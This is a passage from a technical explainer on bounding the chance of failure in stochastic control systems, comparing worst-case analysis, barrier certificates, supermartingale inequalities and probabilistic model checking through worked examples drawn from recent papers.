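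Random disturbances mostly cancel out. If they are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, each has a variance of 1/3. (The paper gives 1/3 as a limit on the standard deviation, but it is the variance of the uniform distribution.) Once the system settles, its variance V satisfies V = 0.99²V + 1/3, so V = 16.75 and the standard deviation is about 4.1. The guaranteed limit of −100 is therefore more than 24 standard deviations below the average.

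A uniform disturbance has no chance of being exactly −1 at every step. The probability that all 459 disturbances fall in the lowest tenth of their range is 10⁻⁴⁵⁹, and this would typically bring x to about −89. Cosner and colleagues also simulate a disturbance that is −1 with probability 1/6 and 0.2 otherwise. The chance of 459 values of −1 in a row is then about 10⁻³⁵⁷.

Many other sequences would also take x far down, but even together they are extremely unlikely. With uniform disturbances, the chance that x is at or below −50 at any given step is less than 10⁻³², so a system that had taken ten steps a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have reached −50. If x were a vehicle's sideways drift in metres, a designer relying on the worst case would leave 100 metres of clear space for a vehicle that usually stays within about 8.

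Most of this gap comes from letting the disturbances push in the same direction every time. Suppose instead that the adversary must choose a distribution with zero mean between −1 and 1 at each step, though it can base the choice on everything that has happened so far. Its most disruptive choice is −1 or 1 with equal probability, which raises the long-run standard deviation only from 4.1 to 7.1. Cosner and colleagues use information like the zero mean to prove bounds on the probability of failure that are much less pessimistic than the worst case.

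### When worst-case analysis is the right choice

The small probabilities above depend on the disturbances being independent and averaging zero. Real wind can blow from one side for hours. If the average disturbance were −0.3 instead of zero, x would settle around −30, more than seven of the original standard deviations below zero. That would be practically impossible under the original distribution, but the limit of −100 would still hold.

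*Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time Horizon* (Dave, Faros and colleagues, 2023) defends worst-case methods because they need only the range of possible disturbances, whereas a controller designed for one probability distribution performs less well when the real distribution is different. The paper recommends worst-case designs for safety-critical systems that have to withstand attacks or failures, including in cybersecurity.

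When there is a real attacker, how often an event happens by chance may be irrelevant. Suppose an attacker can push the three-state example into a near-miss whenever it is in the normal state, but cannot affect what happens next. A 1,000-step episode would then contain up to 500 near-misses and fail with a probability of 4.9%, nearly 500 times the ordinary figure. The right worst-case analysis here gives the adversary the attacker's actual abilities, making it more realistic than either the ordinary average or the worst path.

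A worst-case figure can also be useful without an attacker, if it is treated as an upper limit. If an uncertainty set has at least a 95% chance of containing the true transition probabilities, the worst-case risk is a valid upper limit with at least 95% confidence. In the three-state example, at most 10.4% of episodes fail. That may be enough to approve a system whose failures are minor, but it would be a mistake to expect one failure in every ten episodes, or to reject the policy in favour of another whose worst case is 10.3%. The limit holds only for errors and disturbances within the range the analyst allowed.

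## How worst-case analysis and step-by-step checks miss failures

The disturbance set of a worst-case analysis is the range of disturbances it allows. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which uses adversarial reinforcement learning to build safe controllers, treats this set as part of the operating conditions under which its guarantees should hold. Choosing the set is difficult. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes known limits on disturbances as uncommon in practice, though most research on safe controllers assumes them.

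### When the set leaves something out

Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, argue that a worst-case design can be more dangerous than one that openly accepts a small risk. A successful worst-case design can fail only outside the set, so its risk is

P(outside the set) × P(failure, given outside)

A probabilistic design also fails in some cases inside the set, but its total risk can still be lower than that of a worst-case design if it handles cases outside the set better. Chen and colleagues expect this to be common because the worst-case designer puts all the effort into cases inside the set.

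The example is a system with two uncertain numbers, p and q, which are independent and Gaussian. p is the rate at which a deviation grows by itself (if p is negative, the deviation dies away), and q is how strongly the system responds to control. In the first of two cases, p has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 10, and q has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. Controller A responds with a lag and keeps the system stable if p is below both 10 and 3q. Controller B responds immediately, in proportion to the deviation, and keeps the system stable if p is below 2q.

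The worst-case designer considers all values of p and q within 17 of their averages. The hardest combination in this box is p = 7 and q = 3. Controller A is stable there, so the designer accepts it. Controller B is unstable there because 7 is greater than 2 × 3, so the designer rejects it, although it fails in only 0.02% of the box. But A fails whenever p is above 10, which is just outside the box and happens 2.3% of the time. A is therefore 112 times as likely to fail as B.

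| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that p or q is outside the box | 9% | 1% |
| Chance that A is unstable | 2.3% | 0.62% |
| Chance that B is unstable | 0.02% | 0.00003% |
| Risk of A relative to B | 112 times | 22,000 times |
| Largest deviation that A always tolerates | 2 standard deviations | 2.5 standard deviations |
| Largest deviation that B always tolerates | 2.5 standard deviations | 4.25 standard deviations |

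The last two rows, which are not in the paper, show how much the result depends on the shape of the box. A distance of 17 is 1.7 standard deviations for p but 3.4 for q, so the box covers much more extreme values of q than of p, and A's weakness is in p. If the box extended the same number of standard deviations in both directions, B would tolerate a larger box than A in both cases, and worst-case analysis would select B. The size of the box also matters. In the first case, both controllers would pass at a distance of 16 and fail at 18.

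The example is therefore weaker evidence against worst-case design than the ratios suggest. However, choosing a better box requires knowing how much p and q vary, and worst-case methods are meant to work without that kind of information. A larger box can't remove the problem entirely either. Chen and colleagues prove that if a linear controller stabilises a linear system for every parameter value in a finite range, some value outside the range makes the system unstable, though they don't show that such values are likely.

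### Noise beyond the cut-off

In that example, p and q stay fixed for the life of the system, but new noise enters at every step, so over a long run it has many chances to fall outside the disturbance set.

Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so a worst-case analysis has to cut it off somewhere. *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* (2025) uses an ellipsoid that contains a chosen share of the noise, such as 99%. This guarantees that the state will be in the intended set with at least that probability at a given step, but not over the whole run.

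For a single Gaussian disturbance, a cut-off of four standard deviations leaves out about six values in 100,000. A controller that takes ten steps a second would meet one beyond the cut-off about every 26 minutes, and would have a 99.8% chance of meeting at least one in 100,000 steps. With several variables, an ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations in every direction leaves out more, about 110 disturbances in 100,000 for three variables and about 1,400 for six.

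However, a disturbance outside the set need not cause a failure. Consider the system x(k+1) = 0.99x(k) + d(k) from the previous section, now with Gaussian d that has a standard deviation of 0.25. With a cut-off of four standard deviations, the disturbance set is again −1 to 1, and the states from −100 to 100 form a robust invariant set. A disturbance of 1.1 breaks the assumption behind the guarantee, but it can push x out of the invariant set only if x is very close to the edge. This practically never happens, because the long-run standard deviation of x is only 1.8.

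The chance of leaving the disturbance set is therefore an upper limit on the chance of leaving the invariant set, and often a very loose one. For Gaussian noise, the analyst needs to raise the cut-off only from 4 to about 5.3 standard deviations to keep the chance of any disturbance exceeding the cut-off in 100,000 steps below 1%. This widens the invariant set from ±100 to ±133.

This assumes the noise is Gaussian even in its extremes, which are the hardest part to check. Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom has a similar bell shape but produces extreme values more often. Noise drawn from it with the same standard deviation would exceed the original cut-off about 360 times in 100,000 steps instead of six. Meeting the 1% target would then require a cut-off of about 35 standard deviations.

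### Failures missing from the data

A model learned from data can leave out the failure. Suppose a developer runs the three-state example until it has visited the near-miss state 5,000 times, which takes about 5 million steps, or nearly six days at ten steps a second. Each visit has a 0.0001 chance of ending in failure, so the chance of seeing no failure is 0.9999^5000, or 61%.

If the developer then builds a model from the observed transitions, every near-miss in the model will lead back to normal, and the developer will conclude from a worst-case analysis that failure is impossible.

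Allowing each probability to be wrong by half would not help, because any probability estimated at zero would stay at zero. If every probability, including those zeros, could be wrong by 0.01, failure would look almost certain, as in the previous section. To get a useful answer, the developer needs other information, such as knowledge of how the system works, to decide which unseen transitions are possible and roughly how likely they are.

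### Safe forever or certain to fail

Some analyses avoid choosing a horizon by asking whether the system can stay safe forever. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that under their assumptions, some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set. This is a worst-case condition, because the system must stay inside such a set under every possible disturbance.

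The theorem assumes that:

- the next state depends continuously on the present state and the disturbance
- the safe region and the disturbance set are both bounded and include their own edges
- the disturbances are independent draws from a single distribution
- the disturbance set matches that distribution exactly, so that no disturbance falls outside it and every part of it has some chance of occurring.

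One direction of the proof is immediate, since a system that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it. For the other direction, let V(x) be the chance of staying safe forever from state x, and suppose V is positive somewhere. The assumptions ensure that V has a maximum, m, at some state in the safe region. At that state, V equals the average of its values at the possible next states. None of those values can exceed m, so the next state almost surely has value m too. By the same reasoning, the system stays among states with value m forever, so m must be 1.

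No allowed disturbance can push the system out of this set of best states, so the set is robustly invariant. If one could, then by continuity all sufficiently similar disturbances would too. Together, these disturbances have a positive probability, which contradicts the previous step. Wu and colleagues credit a closely related result to Tkachev and Abate (2014).

The assumption that the safe region is bounded is essential. A random walk that moves up one unit with probability 0.6 and down one with probability 0.4, and is safe at zero and above, shows why. Starting from zero, it has a one in three chance of never going below zero, because it drifts upward on average. Yet there is no robust invariant set, because enough downward moves in a row would take the walk below zero from any starting point.

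The probability of staying safe forever is either 0 or 1 from the best starting state, but it can fall in between from other states. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the largest robust invariant set fills only 10% of the safe region, but their certification method shows that states in about 43% of the region have at least an 80% chance of staying safe forever. A purely worst-case analysis would reject most of those states.

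### Why the yes-or-no answer hides the time scale

The three-state example has no robust invariant set that excludes failure, because both operating states can lead to it. Its chance of staying safe forever is therefore zero for any positive probability of the fatal transition. But at ten steps a second, the system would last just over three minutes on average if half of near-misses ended in failure, and about 3.2 billion years if one in 10¹⁵ did.

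A tiny change in the safe region can also reverse the result of a worst-case analysis. If d in the system x(k+1) = 0.99x(k) + d(k) is again uniform between −1 and 1, a system that starts at zero stays between −100 and 100 forever. If the limits are −99 and 99, no robust invariant set fits inside them, and the system is certain to leave eventually. But no real deployment would last long enough for this difference to show, because x would practically never reach even −50.

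With Gaussian noise of constant strength, a system will eventually leave any bounded region, however good its controller. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that safety generally cannot be guaranteed under unbounded noise, and instead bounds the probability of leaving the safe region within N steps, so the result depends on the length of the deployment.

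### A refuted guarantee of certain safety

A 2020 theorem appeared to guarantee safety for all time despite Gaussian noise. It used a barrier function, h, which gives each state a score that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, such as the distance to a wall. In a system without noise, a controller can guarantee safety by never letting h fall at a rate greater than h itself. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses.

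*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) applied the same limit to the expected rate of change of h. Its third theorem stated that a system that always obeys this limit stays safe forever with probability 1.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem using Brownian motion, in which a particle moves randomly with no tendency in either direction. Let the particle be safe as long as its position x is at least zero, and let h = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is never below −h in the safe region, so the particle meets the theorem's condition. But it is certain to go below zero eventually. If it starts at x = 1 and its displacement after one time unit has a standard deviation of 1, it has a 32% chance of going below zero within one time unit and a 92% chance within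 100.

The original proof divided time into intervals at the moments when h crossed a chosen level, and worked through the intervals in order. This covers all of time only if the crossings are spread out. Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely many times immediately after first reaching it, so working through the intervals in order never gets past that moment.

So and colleagues cite five later papers that had used the false guarantee. They also give a new proof for another type of barrier function in Clark's paper, which grows to infinity at the edge of the safe region, and derive from it a corrected condition for h:

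μ ≥ σ²/h − h²α(h)

Here μ is the expected rate of change of h, σ is the strength of the noise in h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. As h approaches zero, σ²/h grows without limit unless the noise fades near the edge. The controller would then have to push back with unlimited force, which no real motor can do. Even if it could, the system would still have a positive chance of reaching the edge if the noise were constant and the force grew only in proportion to 1/√h.

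The year before this refutation, *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) gave one set of conditions under which a system is certain to stay safe and another for calculating the probability that a run stays safe. The second set is more useful when safety can't be made certain.

### Checks that look only one step ahead

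Many controllers limit risk one step at a time. The method in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) lets the user set the allowed probability of breaking a safety condition at each step, but that risk can add up over a long run.

*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) sets a target for the long-run average instead. Its controller repeatedly updates a safety margin that should cover the disturbances in at least a chosen share of time intervals. With a 99% target, a run of 10,000 intervals could include about 100 in which a disturbance exceeds the margin, so the average could meet the target even if every run eventually failed.

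The three-state example would pass a check that allowed a failure probability of one in 1,000 at the next step, even during a near-miss.

Wang and colleagues designed their "myopically verifiable" certificates to avoid this problem without making the controller plan far ahead. They first compute F, the chance that the system will stay safe throughout a long window of time, for each state. (Simulation is one way to do this.) The controller then has to obey a limit on how fast F may fall:

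expected rate of change of F ≥ −α(F − (1 − ε))

Here ε is the permitted chance of failure, and α is a positive constant in the experiments. With α = 1 and ε = 0.1, F may fall by up to 0.05 per time unit when it is 0.95, but it must not fall when it is 0.9. When it is 0.85, it must rise by at least 0.05 per time unit. These limits apply to the expected change, so noise can still lower F in a particular run.

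Wang and colleagues prove that if F starts above 1 − ε and the controller always meets this condition, the average of F over all runs never drops below 1 − ε. When α is constant, this holds because the condition also applies to the average, whose permitted rate of decline shrinks to zero as it approaches 1 − ε. The controller checks only the immediate change in F, but F already contains information about the more distant future.

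### Four controllers and a trap

Wang and colleagues compared their controller with three that apply limits only to the immediate future. In the table, the margin is the state's distance above the edge of the safe region.

| Controller | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' controller | The chance of staying safe for the next 10 time units must obey the condition above, with a target of 90% |
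| Stochastic barrier function | The expected margin must not shrink at a rate faster than the margin itself |
| Probabilistic barrier certificate | The margin must meet a similar limit with at least 90% probability |
| CVaR barrier function | The average margin in the worst 10% of outcomes at the next step must be at least 65% of the present margin |

With these settings, the stochastic barrier function uses the same condition as Clark's refuted theorem.

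The first test system has a single state variable, x, which starts at 3 and is safe at 1 or above. To see how much protection each condition gives alone, the researchers made every controller take the riskiest action its condition allowed. Their own controller kept the average chance of staying safe near 0.9, while the chance fell under the other three controllers. Of those three, the CVaR controller did best and the one using a stochastic barrier function did worst.

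The stochastic barrier function did so badly because the riskiest permitted action shrinks the expected margin towards zero, while noise keeps moving the state at random. The margin eventually varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the system has about a 50% chance of being in the unsafe region at any given moment.

In the second system, once x falls to 1.5 or below, the controller can no longer affect it and x drifts down at 3 units per time unit. A state of 1.4 still counts as safe, but on average the drift would carry it into the unsafe region in less than 0.15 time units. The chance of staying safe fell to 0 with the three other controllers, compared with about 0.8 with Wang and colleagues' controller. The other controllers use a margin that measures only the distance to the unsafe region, whereas F also accounts for what usually happens next, so it is already low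 when x is near 1.5.

The result of 0.8 is better than 0 but below the 0.9 target, and the paper does not explain the shortfall. One likely reason is that the controller cannot enforce its condition inside the trap, where its actions have no effect. The abrupt change at 1.5 may also break the theorem's assumption that F varies smoothly.

The researchers also tested a more practical setup, in which the safety condition overrides an ordinary controller only when necessary. Their method again kept the state safe most often in both systems. It also worked when the ordinary controller was a small neural network, using only the network's outputs. In a reinforcement learning test with 11 states, the method kept the learned policy in the safe region, but the safety filter there amounted to a simple rule to step down whenever the state was above 5.

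The guarantee covers a moving window, not the whole life of the system. In these experiments, it requires at least a 90% chance of staying safe during any period of 10 time units. If each period had a 10% chance of failure, independent of earlier periods, only 35% of runs would get through ten periods safely.

Both test systems have only one state variable, and the researchers knew each system's equations and noise exactly. Computing F for a robot with dozens of variables would be much harder. F also depends on the assumed noise, so if the model leaves out a rare gust or a fatal transition, F will be too high and the controller will allow actions more dangerous than they appear.

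## Proving an upper bound on the chance of failure

Wang and colleagues' controller needs the long-run chance of staying safe after starting from each state, which is hard to compute. Proving an upper bound on the chance of failure can be easier. The proof uses a certificate, a function that gives each state a danger score and has properties that an analyst can check one step at a time.

Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, set out the conditions for a common type of certificate, the stochastic barrier function. To prove that a system stays safe with probability at least p, the score must:

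- never be negative
- be at most 1 in every starting state
- be at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state
- never rise on average over one step, from any state where it is at or below 1/(1 − p).

For a 99% guarantee, 1/(1 − p) is 100. A run's score starts at 1 or less and does not tend to rise, and the run can fail only if its score reaches 100.

### From one step to the whole horizon

A random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is called a supermartingale. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often one can climb. If W is a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at W₀, then for any positive λ

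P(W ever exceeds λ) ≤ W₀/λ

A gambler starts with £1, cannot go into debt, plays games that give the player no advantage, and stops on reaching £100. The gambler's expected final wealth is at most £1. If the chance of reaching £100 is q, the expected final wealth is also at least £100 × q, so q is at most 1%. This limit holds for any horizon, because it does not depend on the number of bets.

A system that is certain to fail eventually can't have such a certificate. The analyst can instead let the score rise by up to c per step on average over a fixed horizon of K steps, and add the total allowance, cK, to the starting score. The score plus the unused allowance is then a supermartingale.

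In the three-state example, suppose the scores are 0 for normal, 0.0001 for near-miss and 1 for failed. From a near-miss, the expected next score is 0.0001, so there is no expected rise. From normal, the expected next score is 0.001 × 0.0001, so c is one in ten million. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of failure is therefore at most 0.0001, and the true chance is 0.0000998. Over 10 million steps, the bound reaches 1, which is useless, while the true chance is 0.63.

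The bound depends heavily on the scores. An analyst who scored a near-miss at 0.5, because it is halfway to failure, would get c = 0.0005 and a bound of 0.5 for 1,000 steps. That bound is also valid, but about 5,000 times too high. A tight bound needs scores close to the real failure probabilities, which the analyst is trying to find.

### Ville's bound and Freedman's bound

Engineers often start from a safety margin h, which is negative when the system has failed. If the margin can never exceed B, then B − h can serve as the danger score. Suppose the margin starts at h₀ and its expected value falls by at most c per step. Ville's inequality then gives

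P(failure within K steps) ≤ 1 − (h₀ − cK)/B

With a maximum margin of 10, a starting margin of 8, c = 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30.

This information alone cannot give a better bound. The margin could decline steadily to about 7 and then, at the last step, jump to 10 with probability 0.7 or to just below zero with probability almost 0.3. Its expected value would never fall faster than the limit allows.

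Most physical systems cannot lose their whole margin in one step. Freedman's inequality, from 1975, makes use of this. Cosner and colleagues apply it to safety margins under two extra conditions. The margin may never land more than δ below its expected next value, and the variance of each step may not exceed σ². In return, the margin no longer needs a maximum. The bound is

P(failure within K steps) ≤ (ξ²/(λ + ξ²))^(λ + ξ²) × e^λ

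where λ = (h₀ − cK)/δ is the remaining margin measured in maximum jumps, and ξ² = σ²K/δ² is the accumulated variance on the same scale. The formula applies only while λ is at least zero.

The proof reuses the gambler's argument. The score is now the exponential of the margin lost so far, with a correction for the accumulated variance, and the proof shows that this score is a supermartingale. Because the score is exponential, the ratio of its starting value to its value at failure is small.

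In the same example, suppose δ = 1 and σ² = 0.01. After 100 steps, λ is 7 and ξ² is 1, so the bound is (1/8)⁸ × e⁷, or about 0.00007.

| Steps | Ville's bound | Freedman's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.00007 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.006 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 600 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 700 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | None | None |

By step 800, the permitted decline has used up the whole starting margin, so neither inequality bounds the risk any longer. The system may still be safe.

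Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's bound is at least as tight as Ville's when λ ≥ ξ² and h₀ − cK ≤ B − 2.6δ. Here, these conditions hold for horizons from 59 to 400 steps, although the table shows that Freedman's bound remains tighter at longer horizons too. If the expected margin never fell (c = 0), Ville's bound would be 0.20 for every horizon, while Freedman's would be 0.08 at 1,000 steps but 0.73 at 10,000 because the variance keeps accumulating. Both bounds are valid, so an analyst can use whichever is lower.

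Freedman's inequality is a poor choice for systems that fail in a single step. In the three-state example, a fatal near-miss raises the score from 0.0001 to 1 in one step. With the good scores above, Freedman's inequality gives a bound of 0.19 over 1,000 steps, while Ville's gives 0.0001. A software agent that deletes a database with one command is more like this example than like a vehicle drifting towards a wall.

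### Comparing the bounds with simulations

Cosner and colleagues tested their bound on the system x(k+1) = 0.99x(k) + d(k), for which the worst-case limit of −100 was very pessimistic. For each of three disturbance distributions, they ran 1,000 simulations of up to 400 steps. The bound stayed well above the simulated failure rates but was much less pessimistic than the worst case.

The gap between the bound and the true chance of failure grows quickly with the horizon. If x starts at zero and the disturbances are uniform, the formula limits the chance of falling below −50 to 0.02% over 100 steps, but only to 98% over 400. The true chance is below 10⁻²⁹ in both cases. The proof assumes only that the expected margin keeps at least 99% of its value at each step, so the expected margin it guarantees after 400 steps is less than 2% of the original, even though x actually tends to return to zero.

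They also studied a simulated walking robot that has to avoid a round obstacle. The model treats the robot as a centre of mass at a fixed height, and the controller chooses where to put the foot at each step, three times a second. Random disturbances push the robot off course. The margin is the distance to the obstacle, which has no maximum, so Ville's bound does not apply directly.

The researchers ran 5,000 trials, varying the size of the disturbances and how cautious the controller was, and plotted the failure rates against Freedman's bound. The bound changes gradually with the size of the disturbances, while a worst-case analysis gives only the earliest time at which a collision becomes possible. For example, suppose a robot starts one metre from the obstacle and its controller never lets the expected distance shrink. If each disturbance moves the robot by up to 5 centimetres, the bound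 on the chance of a collision within 30 steps is 0.02%. For disturbances of up to 10 centimetres, it is 8%. The study did not test a physical robot.

Freedman's inequality does not cover Gaussian noise, because the noise can jump by any amount. In *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025) instead apply Ville's inequality to a curved score. They balanced a simulated inverted pendulum under Gaussian noise for 100 steps, or one second. The upper bound on the chance of failure was 21.1% with a score that fell linearly as the margin grew, 0.16% with a squared score, and 0.10% with an exponential score.

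Each score imposes its own condition on the controller, so these figures do not compare three analyses of one policy. A steeper exponential gives a tighter bound only by restricting the controller more.

The simplest way to bound the total chance of failure from several hazards is to add the bounds for each one. Fushimi and colleagues do this for a vehicle passing four obstacles and report a total of 0.30%. However, their settings give at least 0.30% for each obstacle, so the total should be at least 1.2%.

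### Finding certificates for learned policies

An analyst can get a certificate from any source, even a guess, as long as it passes the check, so a neural network can represent the score. The designer trains the network on sampled states and penalises it wherever a condition fails. The network may still break a condition between the samples, so a separate program, the verifier, must check the whole state space. One method divides the space into small cells and bounds the score and its expected next value within each cell. If a cell fails, the designer adds it to the training data and tries again.

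Dividing each variable into 100 cells gives 10,000 cells for a system with two variables and a trillion for one with six. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) lists neural certificates for several tasks, including reaching a target while avoiding danger.

In their own paper, from May 2026, Abate and colleagues look for certificates in value functions, which reinforcement learning already produces. A value function estimates the total discounted reward from each state. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every step it spends in a target region that it will never leave. As it approaches the region, the reward is discounted less, so the value rises. Subtracting the value from its maximum, 1/(1 − γ), gives a score that falls on average until the agent arrives. They prove that this works for a broad class of tasks, including visiting a place again and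 again, provided that the policy succeeds with probability 1 and does not take too long on average.

The idea was tested on a slippery 20 × 20 grid, where a move goes sideways a third of the time. Each of eight tasks had one policy that always succeeds and one that sometimes fails. The check accepted all eight reliable policies and rejected the others, whose success rates ranged from 2% to 83%.

However, the check does not give a probability of failure. It would reject a policy that succeeds 99.9999% of the time just as it rejects one that succeeds 2% of the time. The researchers also computed the value functions exactly, which is possible on a small grid, and left neural approximations to future work.

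A discounted value function can still give a simpler upper bound on the chance of failure. Let V be the expected value of γ^t, where t is the step at which the run fails. If a run fails within T steps, γ^t is at least γ^T, so the chance of such a failure is at most V/γ^T. Over 1,000 steps of the three-state example, where the true chance is 0.010%, the bound is 0.027% with γ = 0.999 and 23% with γ = 0.99.

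### One certificate for a family of models

The certificates so far require the analyst to know the transition probabilities. Mallik and Žikelić published a method in September 2026 that allows for unknown quantities that stay fixed during a run, such as how slippery a floor is. They add the unknown quantity to the state and look for one score that meets the conditions for every value in a given range. This treats the floor as equally slippery everywhere, which avoids the pessimism of a rectangular uncertainty set. Their software finds such scores automatically, but only for systems whose behaviour can be described with polynomials.

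One of the paper's examples is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and is unsafe above 90. Each step adds a push of 0 to 0.6 chosen by the policy, an unknown constant u between −0.25 and −0.125, and noise that averages −0.25. The paper gives each position s a score of 0.011s − u − 0.00002 and uses this score to argue that the walk stays safe with probability at least 10% under every policy. That is wrong for the model as printed, because a policy that always pushes by 0.6 makes the walk drift upwards and almost certainly carries it past 90.

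The score does work for a policy that never pushes. Ville's inequality then shows that the chance of ever passing 90 is at most 23%, for any u. Even this bound is very loose, because the walk moves down by at least 0.375 per step on average and would practically never reach 90.

### Guarantees from sampled runs

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, June 2026) does not use a model of the system. Its method collects 1,000 runs of a trained policy and fits two boundaries around the states that appear safe, one strict and one generous. It then uses the number of runs that break the rules to calculate lower and upper limits on the violation rate. The stated confidence in these limits is 99.9%, which allows a 0.1% chance that the 1,000 runs were misleading.

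The researchers then trained the policy further on situations that lay between the two boundaries, where its safety was uncertain.

| Simulated task | Limits before further training | Limits after |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% |

Ordinary further training left the upper limits at 45% and 43%. The method clearly narrowed the range, but a 10% violation rate is not rare.

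The limits may also be too optimistic. The paper states a general theorem, then a shorter formula for calculating the results. For a boundary with two adjustable parameters and no violations in 1,000 runs, the formula gives a limit of 0.47%, while the theorem gives 0.92%. The guarantee also assumes that deployment will involve the same mix of situations as the sampled runs.

### Reaching a set that is safe forever

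A bound that weakens with every step eventually becomes useless. Wu and colleagues avoid this for systems whose safe region contains a robust invariant set. As the previous section explained, a system can stay safe forever under their assumptions only if its safe region contains such a set. Their procedure has two stages.

The first stage is to compute a robust invariant set, S. This requires the system's equations and the range of possible disturbances, but not the probabilities of those disturbances.

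The second stage bounds the chance of reaching S safely. It requires finding a function g that is zero or negative outside the safe region and grows by at least a factor of γ > 1 at every step until the run reaches S. Since g can't exceed its maximum, H, outside S, a run that starts with g = β must reach S within K = ⌊log(H/β)/log(γ)⌋ + 1 steps. For example, if H is twice β and γ is 1.1, K is 8.

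Requiring this growth under every possible disturbance would be another worst-case analysis. Wu and colleagues require it only for a random sample of M disturbances. For a function with m adjustable coefficients, their theorem asks for

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

With confidence 1 − δ (here δ is an error rate, not a jump size), g then grows as required at each step with probability at least 1 − ε. A run reaches S safely with probability at least (1 − ε)^K, and stays safe forever after that. The software version adds 1 to m. For a polynomial of degree 4 in two variables, which has 15 coefficients, achieving an ε of 3% with 99.9% confidence requires 1,528 samples.

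In the example where the largest robust invariant set fills only 10% of the safe region, the procedure certified 87% of the region in about three minutes. The guaranteed chance of staying safe forever was 97% for states within one step of S, 86% within five and 63% within fifteen. From one starting point, it was 94%. An earlier method for finite horizons guarantees only a 0.97^T chance of staying safe for T steps, which is below 5% after 100 steps.

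The guarantees are still far below the true values. The safe region in this example is a disc, and even from its edge only a disturbance above 0.357 can push the system out. With the distribution Wu and colleagues used, the chance of such a disturbance is about one in ten million. Certifying a risk that small would require an ε of about the same size, and therefore more than 450 million samples.

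A second example, a model of two interacting species, shows how much the sampling adds. The robust invariant set covered 66% of the safe region, a worst-case version of stage two raised the coverage to 80%, and the sampled version raised it to 94%. With a poorly chosen S that covered only 12% of the region, the procedure still certified 89%.

Across nine test systems, the part of the safe region with a guarantee of at least 80% was always larger than the part that either worst-case method could certify. In the largest system, which has six variables, it covered only 19% of the safe region, compared with 6.5% for the robust invariant set. The computations took between 23 seconds and 16 minutes.

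### Larger systems and uncertain models

Six variables is a small number for a robot. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients with two variables, 210 with six and 46,376 with thirty, and the number of samples and the size of the optimisation problem grow with the number of coefficients. The walking robot in Cosner and colleagues' study also has six variables, but only because the model leaves out most of the machine. Their bound would apply to a real robot only if someone showed that the effects of everything the model omits stay within the assumed disturbances.

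Some errors in the model don't invalidate Freedman's bound, which needs only upper limits on the jumps and the variance. The bound still holds if the disturbances change, as long as they stay within both limits and the expected margin falls no faster than assumed. But a missing transition is as harmful here as in worst-case analysis. If the model in the three-state example omitted the fatal transition, a score of 0 for both operating states would seem to prove that the risk is zero.

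A language-model agent has no equations for calculating an expected next score, so an analyst would have to estimate it from sampled runs. Those runs may never include the rare action that causes the failure.

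## Computing long-run risk from a model or from short runs

Certificates give an upper bound on the chance of failure, but the bound is often loose. An analyst who knows the transition probabilities can calculate the exact chance if the system has few enough states.

### Working backwards from the horizon

The chance of failing within n steps depends on where the next step leads and on the chance of failing in the n − 1 steps after that:

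Fₙ(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s) Fₙ₋₁(s′)

This is the worst-case recursion from earlier without the adversary, and it starts from the same values. For the three-state example, writing N for the normal state and M for the near-miss, it becomes

Nₙ = 0.999Nₙ₋₁ + 0.001Mₙ₋₁

Mₙ = 0.9999Nₙ₋₁ + 0.0001

| Steps left | Chance of failure from normal | Chance of failure from near-miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0001 |
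| 2 | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.0000002 | 0.0001001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000998 | 0.0001997 |
| 10 million | 0.632 | 0.632 |

A run that starts in a near-miss is twice as likely to fail within 1,000 steps as one that starts in the normal state. Over 10 million steps the starting state hardly matters, because starting in a near-miss adds a risk of 0.0001 only once.

### Probabilistic model checking

Programs such as PRISM and Storm automate this calculation, which computer scientists call probabilistic model checking. The user describes, in a formal language, the system and the quantity to compute, such as the probability of reaching the failed state within 1,000 steps. The program lists every state the system can reach and computes that quantity. To check a learned policy, the program looks up the policy's action in each state.

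The list of states is the bottleneck because it grows exponentially with the number of variables, like the grids and cells in earlier sections. With six variables at 100 levels each, storing one eight-byte value per state takes 8,000 gigabytes. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, put the usual limit for grid methods at four or five variables, unless the system has special structure. A language-model agent is far beyond this limit because its state includes all the text in its context.

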